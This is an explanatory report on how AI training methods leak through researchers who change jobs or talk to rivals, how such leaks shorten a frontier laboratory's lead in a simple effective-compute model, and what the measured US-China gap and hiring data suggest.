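# How AI training know-how leaks through people and wears down a technical lead

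## What an algorithmic insight is and how it differs from model weights

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies combine these insights with computing power and data to train AI models, and a company with better insights gets a more capable model from the same chips and data. Companies keep many of these methods secret. But because the methods are ideas, the people who work with them still know them when they change jobs, give a talk or have dinner with a friend from a rival firm.

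Training produces a second valuable asset, the model weights. These are the very long list of numbers that make up most of an AI model, and training adjusts them until the model responds well. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. California's SB 53 (2025), a state law on the most advanced models, defines a weight in much the same way but does not define training methods. It requires large developers to publish how they secure their unreleased weights.

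A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. SB 53 defines frontier models as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no computing threshold and a boundary that moves as the technology improves. The capability definition works better for questions about leakage, because a follower who learns a more efficient training method needs fewer operations to reach the same capability and could arrive at the frontier while staying under a fixed threshold.

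A laboratory's lead is the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how advanced AI might develop, Dean (2025) expected China to stay about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027. Lead-dependent plans are strategies for advanced AI that work only if one laboratory or country stays ahead long enough to carry them out. One example is "Plan C", which the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes from draft research notes. Plan C assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. When its AI systems can automate AI research, the company stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on safety work. If such a company plans a seven-month pause because it believes it is nine months ahead, but leaked methods have cut its true lead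 to four months, a rival will overtake it about four months into the pause.

### RAND's definition and its three classes

The most detailed account of what counts as an insight comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, published in July 2026. It draws on a workshop and follow-up talks with 20 experts in AI and security. It defines insights as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems, or some similar feature. The definition covers both the underlying idea and the practical work of making it run. It excludes chips, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes general machine-learning knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working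 out how to adjust each weight, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

The word "materially" makes the boundary of this definition vague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set no threshold and leave each company to decide which of its insights are sensitive. Because the definition excludes public knowledge, outsiders cannot point to a current example. The techniques RAND uses as illustrations have all been published, so strictly speaking they were secrets worth protecting only before publication.

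RAND sorts insights by the stage of development at which they apply. Training insights change what a laboratory trains or how it does so. For example, a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, reported that laboratories usually chose models that were too large. That finding can be stated in one sentence, but it changes how a laboratory should spend a very large sum of money.

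Post-training insights improve a model after the main, expensive round of training is over. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the laboratory then trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. The resulting model follows instructions far better than the raw model.

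Inference insights make a finished model run faster, more cheaply or better ("inference" means running a model). In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them. Under the right conditions, this takes less time than having the large model produce every word itself.

### What makes an insight easy to leak

The Chinchilla finding and a complete training system both count as insights, but they would leak from a company in very different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: size, access, medium and observability. They also list transferability and shelf life, which affect how much the insight is worth to whoever gets it.

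Size means how much someone has to convey. A person can memorize a new prompt format or a tuning trick and explain it in a few sentences of conversation, but a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for one person to memorize.

Access means how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some secrets, but engineers and operations staff have to know many techniques before the company can use them, and each additional person is another possible source of a leak. In an earlier report on securing weights, RAND (2024) made this point about a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins. Researchers need the details to improve the model, engineers need them to make it efficient, and the information is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer".

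An insight's medium is where it is held, which may be source code, design documents, slides for management, the weights themselves or somebody's head. Usually it is in several of these at once. A training recipe that exists in code, internal documentation and its developers' memories can be obtained through computer intrusion, document theft or skillfully questioning a developer. Securing the code repository doesn't prevent the last two.

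Observability is the degree to which outsiders can infer the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. At the other extreme, anyone who used an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, could see the general concept. (Seeing the concept is still some way from knowing how to train such a model.)

The remaining two properties, transferability and shelf life, help explain what an attacker would target. An insight transfers well if it works across different model families, hardware and tasks. Its shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or others discover it independently, which may take weeks or years. A recipient needs time to apply an insight, so a technique that will be common knowledge in six weeks is of little use to a team that needs three months to build it in.

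Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. Their workshop participants pointed to the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an idea that could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is expert judgment, and nobody has measured the correlation across a sample of insights. Still, the transformer is important enough that this one case makes size a poor guide to what needs protecting.

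### Using one model and building many

Stolen weights are useful almost at once. RAND named only two other things a thief would need: enough computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Prices have changed since, but the weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, similarly argues that the file holds the results of months of engineering, curated data and computing, which a competitor could run, adapt or sell access to at negligible extra cost.

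*CloakLM* goes further and claims that such a theft would eliminate the developer's competitive advantage. That seems too strong for a frontier laboratory. The thief has one model, which becomes more outdated every month, while the laboratory still has the people and methods to train the next one. A skilled team can recover some of the developer's techniques by studying the weights, but the weights would leave out much of what went into the training.

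Unlike model weights, an algorithmic insight is not useful immediately. The recipient first has to understand it, adapt it to their own code and hardware, and carry out a training run with their own chips, data and engineers. They can then reuse it on later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the difference as one between using a particular frontier model and being able to build such models.

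RLHF illustrates the difference. Suppose an adversary had learned the core of the method before researchers described it publicly in 2017. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but it could have made any language model it was able to train much more usable, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation.

The value of an algorithmic insight depends on how much hardware the recipient has. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a technique that halves the computing needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of anyone who adopts it. For a laboratory with 100,000 chips, that is like getting another 100,000. A university group with 100 chips gains the equivalent of 100 more, which is not enough to reach the frontier, but it could use the technique to close a narrower gap or pass it on to someone with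 more hardware.

Better methods saved the Chinese company DeepSeek a great deal of computing, but it still needed a lot of hardware to use them. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computing, at least in part because of better methods. DeepSeek reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for V3's final training run. That figure excluded all the earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

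Post-training and inference insights take the least hardware to use. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and improve it with techniques that need little computing power, such as further training on a small dataset or better prompting. A small team, or even one person, could therefore use a leaked insight of this sort.

### The difference in size

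Dean compares the two assets by how much data a spy would have to get out in a month: 1 kilobyte for the key insights and 2 terabytes for the weights. The forecast describes this as a difference of around a million times, but its own figures give a ratio of two billion (2 × 10^12 bytes to 10^3 bytes).

A kilobyte of English is about 170 words, which a person can read aloud in just over a minute. Moving 2 terabytes in a month requires a steady flow of about 770 kilobytes a second. A company can look for a flow like that or prevent it, so Dean treats limits on high-bandwidth connections out of data centres as the main step in protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders. Those limits would not stop someone from emailing a kilobyte of text.

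The kilobyte figure is an assumption, though. Dean takes the 10 kilobytes of information from the past month that would be most useful to a rival, and counts the loss of a tenth of it as a serious theft. Nobody has shown that a frontier laboratory's monthly progress fits in so little text. A pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would come to 2 megabytes, which is still only about the size of a photograph. For an insight of that size, the ratio really would be a million.

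A spy may not need to move any data to steal the smaller insights. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. The number is a rough guess, but whether someone can remember an insight doesn't depend on how many people have access.

### Written and tacit knowledge

Knowledge in a person's head comes in two forms, which leak differently. Written knowledge is anything that could be fully put on paper, such as the Chinchilla finding or the settings of a training run, even if a researcher carries it only in memory. It can pass to someone else in a single conversation. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully write down, such as an engineer's feel for whether an odd wobble in a training run is harmless or the start of a failure. It passes mainly through working together. The usual summary of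 tacit knowledge is Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) takes as a starting point.

People usually need some tacit knowledge to apply written instructions. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper on how skills pass from experts to novices, argues that people acquire this knowledge by working alongside someone more experienced, which makes the expert's time the bottleneck. It adds that nobody can seize such knowledge, since it is embodied in the person. The paper is about how workers pay for their training, but the same property affects leakage, because a spy cannot copy tacit knowledge from a server and an employer cannot take it back from someone who leaves.

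*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* reports that language models can extract some tacit knowledge from records of what experts do and help pass it to novices. If this works on AI researchers' daily work, some know-how that now moves only with people would become text, which is much easier to steal.

Encryption protects a file of model weights by scrambling it so that only someone with the key can read it. A newer technique, confidential computing, uses special hardware to keep the weights shielded even while the model runs. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible security measures. Confidential computing and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights both ranked among the ten most important. Measures like these suit weights because hardly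 anyone needs to read them. As RAND observed, most work with a model does not require free access to the full file. An engineer can send the model questions all day through an interface that never gives out the weights.

A training method doesn't allow this arrangement. A researcher has to understand the method to apply it, improve it or find the bug in it, and then carries it unencrypted in memory. Encrypting the documents still keeps out a hacker who never had permission to read them, but it doesn't affect what an authorized reader remembers. To address that risk, Gekker and colleagues call for vetting the staff who have access to sensitive AI capabilities.

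## How leaked insights shorten a lead

A rival that learns one of the leader's training methods gets more out of the chips it already has. How much this helps the rival catch up depends on how fast the leader's methods are improving. If a year of research saved only a few per cent of computing power, a rival that learned all of it would gain very little. Published estimates of the rate vary widely but are far higher than that.

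### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new model matches last year's with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled in a year.

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-used collections of English text. The score on these tests reflects how well a model predicts the next word. Earlier research had found that the prediction error L falls in a regular way as a model gets more weights (N) and more training text (D):

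L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues let N and D grow with the calendar year, so that a 2020 model could perform like a larger 2015 model, or like one trained on more text. From the size of this effect, they found that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is roughly a threefold gain each year, the figure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use when they warn that leaked insights could save an adversary years of work.

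The estimate covers only the main round of training, and its data stop in 2023. It also implies a total gain of about 22,000 times over nine years, but no comparison within the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times. More importantly for leakage, it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If some were keeping good methods secret, that assumption is false, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

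Newer estimates rely on different data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) and 179 models into a single scale of capability, then estimated how much less training newer models needed to reach a given level. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year. This calculation required knowing how much extra computing raises capability when methods stay the same, which they could measure only in three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Depending on the family used, the estimate ranged from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year.

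Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices instead, and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and fiercer competition. To remove these effects, they considered only open-weight models, which many companies can host and therefore sell close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the 2024 estimate and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price study measures the cost of running models and the 2024 study measures the cost of training them.

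A follower may care most about how little compute it needs to reach a capability that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimates how many times smaller that compute requirement gets each year. The 60× in the title comes from weighting some capability levels more heavily. The median across levels was 16×, and the author's overall guess was 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×. Catching up can also involve distillation, or training on another model's outputs, which doesn't require an insight to leak.

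At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews most of this literature. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led both Ho studies, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

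Not all of this progress can leak through people. Ho suspects that most of it comes from better training data. A researcher can remember how a laboratory filters its text or generates artificial examples, but can't memorize a dataset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to assemble. The rate of progress that people can leak is therefore somewhat lower than the measured rate.

### A simple model of the leak delay

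A small model turns these rates into months of lead. It is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers.

Suppose the leader's methods become g times as efficient each year, and a rival gets each insight after a leak delay of d years, whether through a leak or its own discovery. The rival is always using the methods the leader had d years ago, so the leader's efficiency advantage settles at g^d. With g = 3 and a delay of six months, the advantage is the square root of 3, or about 1.7.

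The leader may also have more chips. If it has C times the rival's computing power, its advantage in effective compute is C × g^d. To express this in time, ask how long the rival will take to grow by that factor. Its effective compute rises g-fold a year through better methods and k-fold through more hardware, so:

lead in years = log(C × g^d) / log(g × k)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so k = 5. If the leader also has five times the rival's computing power, with g = 3 and a one-year delay, it has 5 × 3 = 15 times the rival's effective compute. The rival's effective compute also grows 15-fold a year, so the rival is exactly 12 months behind. The table gives the lead in months for other delays and for slower and faster progress.

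| Leak delay | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 months | 10.6 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| 3 months | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| None (instant leakage) | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

Even if insights leak instantly, the leader stays about seven months ahead at g = 3, because the rival still has only a fifth of the chips. Leakage shortens the lead more when methods improve faster. Cutting the delay from one year to none shortens the lead by 2.7 months at g = 1.6, 4.9 months at g = 3 and 7.1 months at g = 10. Any of these would be a serious loss for a company that plans to use a lead of 12 months or less for safety work.

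The lead is shorter between companies of similar size. If C = 1, the leader has no hardware advantage, so at g = 3 a one-year delay gives a lead of 4.9 months and instant leakage gives none. This is probably closer to the position of the big American laboratories relative to one another, so one of them could lose its whole lead to another through leaks. In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, a spread of just over four months.

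The model simplifies by assuming that hardware ratios stay constant, progress is smooth and insights flow only from leader to follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies with more computing power also copy from those with less, especially when the smaller company publishes its models. It adds that a rival that understands a new model's methods on the day of release still has to train its own, which might take three months while the leader moves on. A rival that hears about a method while the leader is still planning its training run can start at about the same time, which is one reason leaks through people can do more damage than copying a finished model.

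### One theft compared with a steady leak

Stolen weights affect the lead differently from leaked insights. On the day of the theft, the rival has the leader's best model and the gap is zero. Three months later, the leader has a better model and is three months ahead. A 12-month lead takes 12 months to recover fully, when the rival's own models are as good as the one it stole. This assumes that the rival learns no methods from the weights and doesn't train new models on the stolen model's output. Doing either would slow the leader's recovery.

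Now suppose there is no theft, but leaks cut the delay from a year to three months. At g = 3, the lead falls from 12 months to 8.3 and stays there for as long as the leaks continue. The theft does more harm over the first year, when it leaves an average lead of six months. Over two years, the average lead is 9 months after the theft and 8.3 months with the leaks, so the leaks do more harm in the long run.

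For a plan that depends on a lead, though, the timing of a theft matters more than any average. After a theft, the gap reopens only because the leader keeps improving, so if someone steals a company's newest model during a pause for safety work, the gap stays closed. Such a theft erases the company's whole lead, whereas the leak would have shortened it by nearly four months.

The lead may not recover, even if the leader keeps making progress, if someone steals a model that can automate AI research. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that this was the scenario to fear most. The thief could use copies of the model to invent new methods and would no longer have to wait for the leader's insights to leak.

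How bad this would be depends partly on whether automated research can keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this as requiring AI to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, and the research each chip can perform to grow quickly enough. The second condition is met if doubling all research done so far at least doubles the output per chip. The paper's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of output per chip, just above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, which is closely related to g in the leak model. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest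 fifth.

A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only about a fifth as many copies of the stolen AI researcher, so the leader could still pull away. Tadepalli's calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which could slow both sides. But AI companies already report that their models speed up internal research, so this exception applies to some extent before research is fully automated. Each more capable generation of weights would give a thief more help in producing the next one.

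### Are protected insights worth 10 to 100 times the computing power?

Aschenbrenner also made the best-known estimate of the value of secrecy. Because American laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, he expected them to move years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret, an advantage that "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

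The estimate assumes that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. Rivals would therefore have to neither hear about the leader's insights nor find them independently for two to four years. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, one to two years would be enough. That is still a long time in a field where several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

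In the leak model, with g = 3 and a fivefold hardware advantage, a tenfold advantage in methods gives a lead of about 17 months, and a hundredfold advantage gives about 27 months. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years, which would leave some room for safety work, with one of only one or two months. In this model, leakage alone doesn't shorten the lead to one or two months. Even if every insight leaked at once, the leader's hardware advantage would also have to shrink from fivefold to between 1.25 and 1.6. Aschenbrenner thinks China could build more data centres than the United States, so the argument is consistent, but the worst case requires both leaked insights and a smaller hardware advantage.

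Another objection is that the value of an insight depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the historical gains. They trained small models and removed modern improvements one at a time to see how much more computing each model then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computing. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains together predicted nearly three times the improvement that the full set produced. A rival who collected several leaked techniques could likewise gain less from the combination than the separate gains would suggest.

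They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order while maintaining a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and by extending the trend they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 computing levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. In small training runs, all the improvements together raised efficiency less than 100-fold.

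Those results weaken the case for a large multiplier that any recipient could use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme scenario in which better methods add nothing once there is too little computing power to exploit them. A university group that obtained a frontier laboratory's methods might be in roughly that position.

A major Chinese laboratory would still get much of the benefit. In Epoch AI's reading of the same experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 times to 26 times as computing power increased thirtyfold. If that pattern held, a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's computing power would still get about half the leader's multiplier. This is also a long extrapolation, since the experiments used fewer than 10^18 operations and the conclusions extend to around 10^23.

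Scale can even make a leak more valuable. If an idea looks unimpressive in a small test and works only in a large one, somebody has to spend a great deal to discover this. Many other ideas look good in small tests and fail in larger ones. An employee can save a rival a lot of failed experiments with a few words about which ideas worked in the large runs.

A tenfold advantage from secrecy therefore seems possible if a leader can protect its methods for a year or two. A hundredfold advantage would need much longer secrecy, or an unpublished invention comparable to the transformer. Historically, a few inventions produced most of the gains, so how much a leak hurts the leader also depends heavily on which invention leaks. The leak model doesn't capture this because it uses a smooth rate g.

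### The measured gap between the United States and China

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas, Digital Today reported. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

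Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer on some tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (2026) noted that it ranked third on one widely used index. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks, so the gap depends on the skill tested.

The size of a lead also depends on how one measures it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and even then different methods give different results. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had lagged closed ones by an average of four months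 since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. But it also reports that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. One reason for such differences is that scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analyst can match a follower to the next leading model above or below it, or fit smooth lines through both groups, and each choice gives a different answer.

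All these comparisons use released models. A laboratory with a stronger model that it has not released has a longer lead than they show.

In the leak model, the measured gap is not enough to determine how much secrecy contributes, because the answer also depends on the hardware advantage. With CAISI's eight-month gap, g = 3 and k = 5, the leak delay is about two months if American laboratories have five times the computing power of Chinese companies, and nearly eight months if they have three times as much. With a tenfold advantage, the model predicts a gap of more than ten months even when every insight leaks instantly. Chinese companies would then be doing better than their hardware and perfect access to American methods could explain.

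Nobody outside the companies knows the right ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but it lacks good data on most companies' total budgets. Export controls, smuggled chips and rented cloud computing also change the ratio over time. The effect of distillation is uncertain too. Ho guesses that it could shrink a tenfold hardware disadvantage severalfold, while Interconnects judges that it played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3.

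Even an exact figure for the leak delay would combine leaked insights with ones the rival discovered on its own. Telling them apart requires evidence about how particular methods spread, including which researchers moved between companies and what they knew when they left.

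## Researchers who change employers

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge to their new employer even if they steal nothing. These moves are better documented publicly than the other ways knowledge leaves a laboratory, because researchers announce them, data companies count them and former employers sometimes sue.

### What a departing researcher takes

Suppose someone spends two years running large training experiments at one frontier lab and then joins another. They remember the main ideas and some implementation details, such as the rough settings of the biggest runs and which part of the system kept failing.

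Researchers who change employers also know what didn't work. If their former laboratory tested 20 ideas at $5 million each (an invented figure) and two succeeded, a researcher who can name those two could save the new employer up to $90 million in experiments and the months needed to run them.

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most coveted researchers bring judgement about what to try next, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other sought-after scientists. Recruiting matters for leakage because tacit knowledge is often spread across a group. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. People who have worked together can probably rebuild a method faster than any one of them could alone.

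Some departing employees also copy files, which preserves the information exactly and completely but usually leaves traces in computer logs. An employee's memory is partial and goes out of date, but nobody can search it or confirm that the employee has forgotten something.

An engineer who has become good at debugging training runs can legally use that general skill anywhere. But general skill is hard to separate from a former employer's secrets. A researcher's hunch that a certain kind of idea won't work at large scale may come from dozens of confidential experiments, and the researcher may no longer remember which ones.

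### Moves between frontier laboratories

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up by hiring its rivals' staff. After its Llama models disappointed in April, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began contacting researchers personally. By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek news site To Vima. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic. Some offers reached $100 million in total pay, but they were for talent as well as knowledge, so they don't show how much Meta would have paid for the knowledge alone.

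Two researchers recruited to Meta's new laboratory returned to OpenAI after less than a month, TrendForce reported, citing Wired. A researcher who leaves and returns like this can carry information in both directions.

The moves continued in 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and had helped invent the transformer, went to OpenAI in the same week that Jumper announced his move to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI as a tightly connected field in which companies hire from the same small pool of researchers.

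Well-known researchers may not be typical of the workforce. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported broader figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% joined one of three direct rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

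Zeki also compared hires with exits. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A growing company still leaks know-how, because people who leave take what they know with them. But the ratios suggest which companies gain most from these moves. Anthropic hired far more people with experience elsewhere than it lost, so if it is ahead, job moves may lengthen its lead. Meta's 2025 hiring campaign had the opposite effect, since Meta was behind and hired from the leaders.

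The published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of staff who leave each year, which they do not report directly. If a company's headcount grows by a fraction G in a year and it hires R people for each one who leaves, the number who leave equals G / (R − 1) of its starting headcount. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. At those growth rates, the number of such staff who leave each year is about 14% of the year's average headcount at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. These estimates combine growth over several years with hiring ratios from 2025, so they could easily be off by several percentage points.

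By August 2026, 13 of the 29 researchers named on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind, a departure rate of about 11% a year.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people at a laboratory know an insight, 10% of them leave each year, and half of those who leave join rivals. Then 50 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 2.5 people carry the insight to a rival each year. If departures happen independently and at a steady rate, the first of these people joins a rival after an average of 1/2.5 = 0.4 years, or about five months.

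The table keeps the same departure rates and changes the number of people who know the insight.

| People who know | Carriers a year | Average wait for the first | Chance of at least one within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 years | 22% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 71% |
| 200 | 10 | 5 weeks | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 week | Nearly 100% |

The last row matches Dean's rough guess at how many employees had broad access to insights. A laboratory with that many would lose one of them to a rival every week.

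These waits are for the first carrier to reach any rival, and a particular rival usually waits longer. If the 2.5 carriers split among Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the proportions Zeki found for people who left DeepMind, Anthropic would get about one a year and OpenAI about one every 21 months.

People also tend to leave in groups. If carriers always moved in threes, the average wait for the first group would be more than 14 months, but the rival would get three people who could fill the gaps in each other's memories. The example also assumes that all 50 people know the insight from the start. A new idea usually begins with a few people, so its early risk of leaking is closer to the risk in the first row of the table.

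A researcher who knows an insight and joins a rival may keep quiet about it or work on something unrelated. The example therefore gives the rate at which rivals get the chance to learn an insight, but not the share of those chances they use.

### Evidence from patents

Economists have studied that second matter mainly through patents. A patent lists its inventors, their employer and the earlier patents it builds on, so economists can track people and ideas from one company to another.

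In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut examined important semiconductor patents and the later patents that cited them. They compared the citing patents with similar ones that did not cite the originals, because patents in the same technical field cluster geographically anyway. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, the citing patents were more likely than the comparison patents to come from the same region as the original. They then traced the careers of major patent holders and found that moves between companies helped explain this local spread of knowledge.

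That leaves open what the hiring company learns from a particular recruit. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu followed engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones and used patent citations to measure how much knowledge moved with them. Transfer was more likely when the hiring company relied less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core areas. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country.

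Applied to AI, these results suggest that a frontier laboratory would learn less from one more language-model researcher than a newer company would. A laboratory with hundreds of such researchers has its own habits and already knows much of what a new recruit knows. But the recruit could save the laboratory several months on one important problem, and patent citations would probably not show this.

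Patents are an imperfect guide to secrets because they record inventions that companies have chosen to disclose. Citations can also reflect what a company's lawyers or a patent examiner found. The most valuable methods at AI laboratories are often unpatented and unpublished. The studies give good reason to think that engineers take knowledge with them when they change employers, but they don't provide a rate to use in the leak model.

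### What contracts can stop

Almost every technology company asks its staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to disclose or use the company's secrets after they leave. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also required departing employees to certify that they had returned or deleted all confidential material. A confidentiality agreement makes the rules clear and gives the employer a basis for suing, but it doesn't stop anyone from taking a similar job at a rival, where their former employer has little chance of noticing a breach.

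A noncompete agreement avoids the problem of detection by barring an employee from working for a competitor for a set time. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, makes these agreements void in nearly all employment. English courts can enforce them if they go no further than reasonably necessary to protect the business.

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses noncompete agreements to keep staff from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers reportedly face up to a year of "garden leave," during which the company pays them not to work for a competitor. Google defended its noncompetes as standard, while critics warned that they could push researchers abroad.

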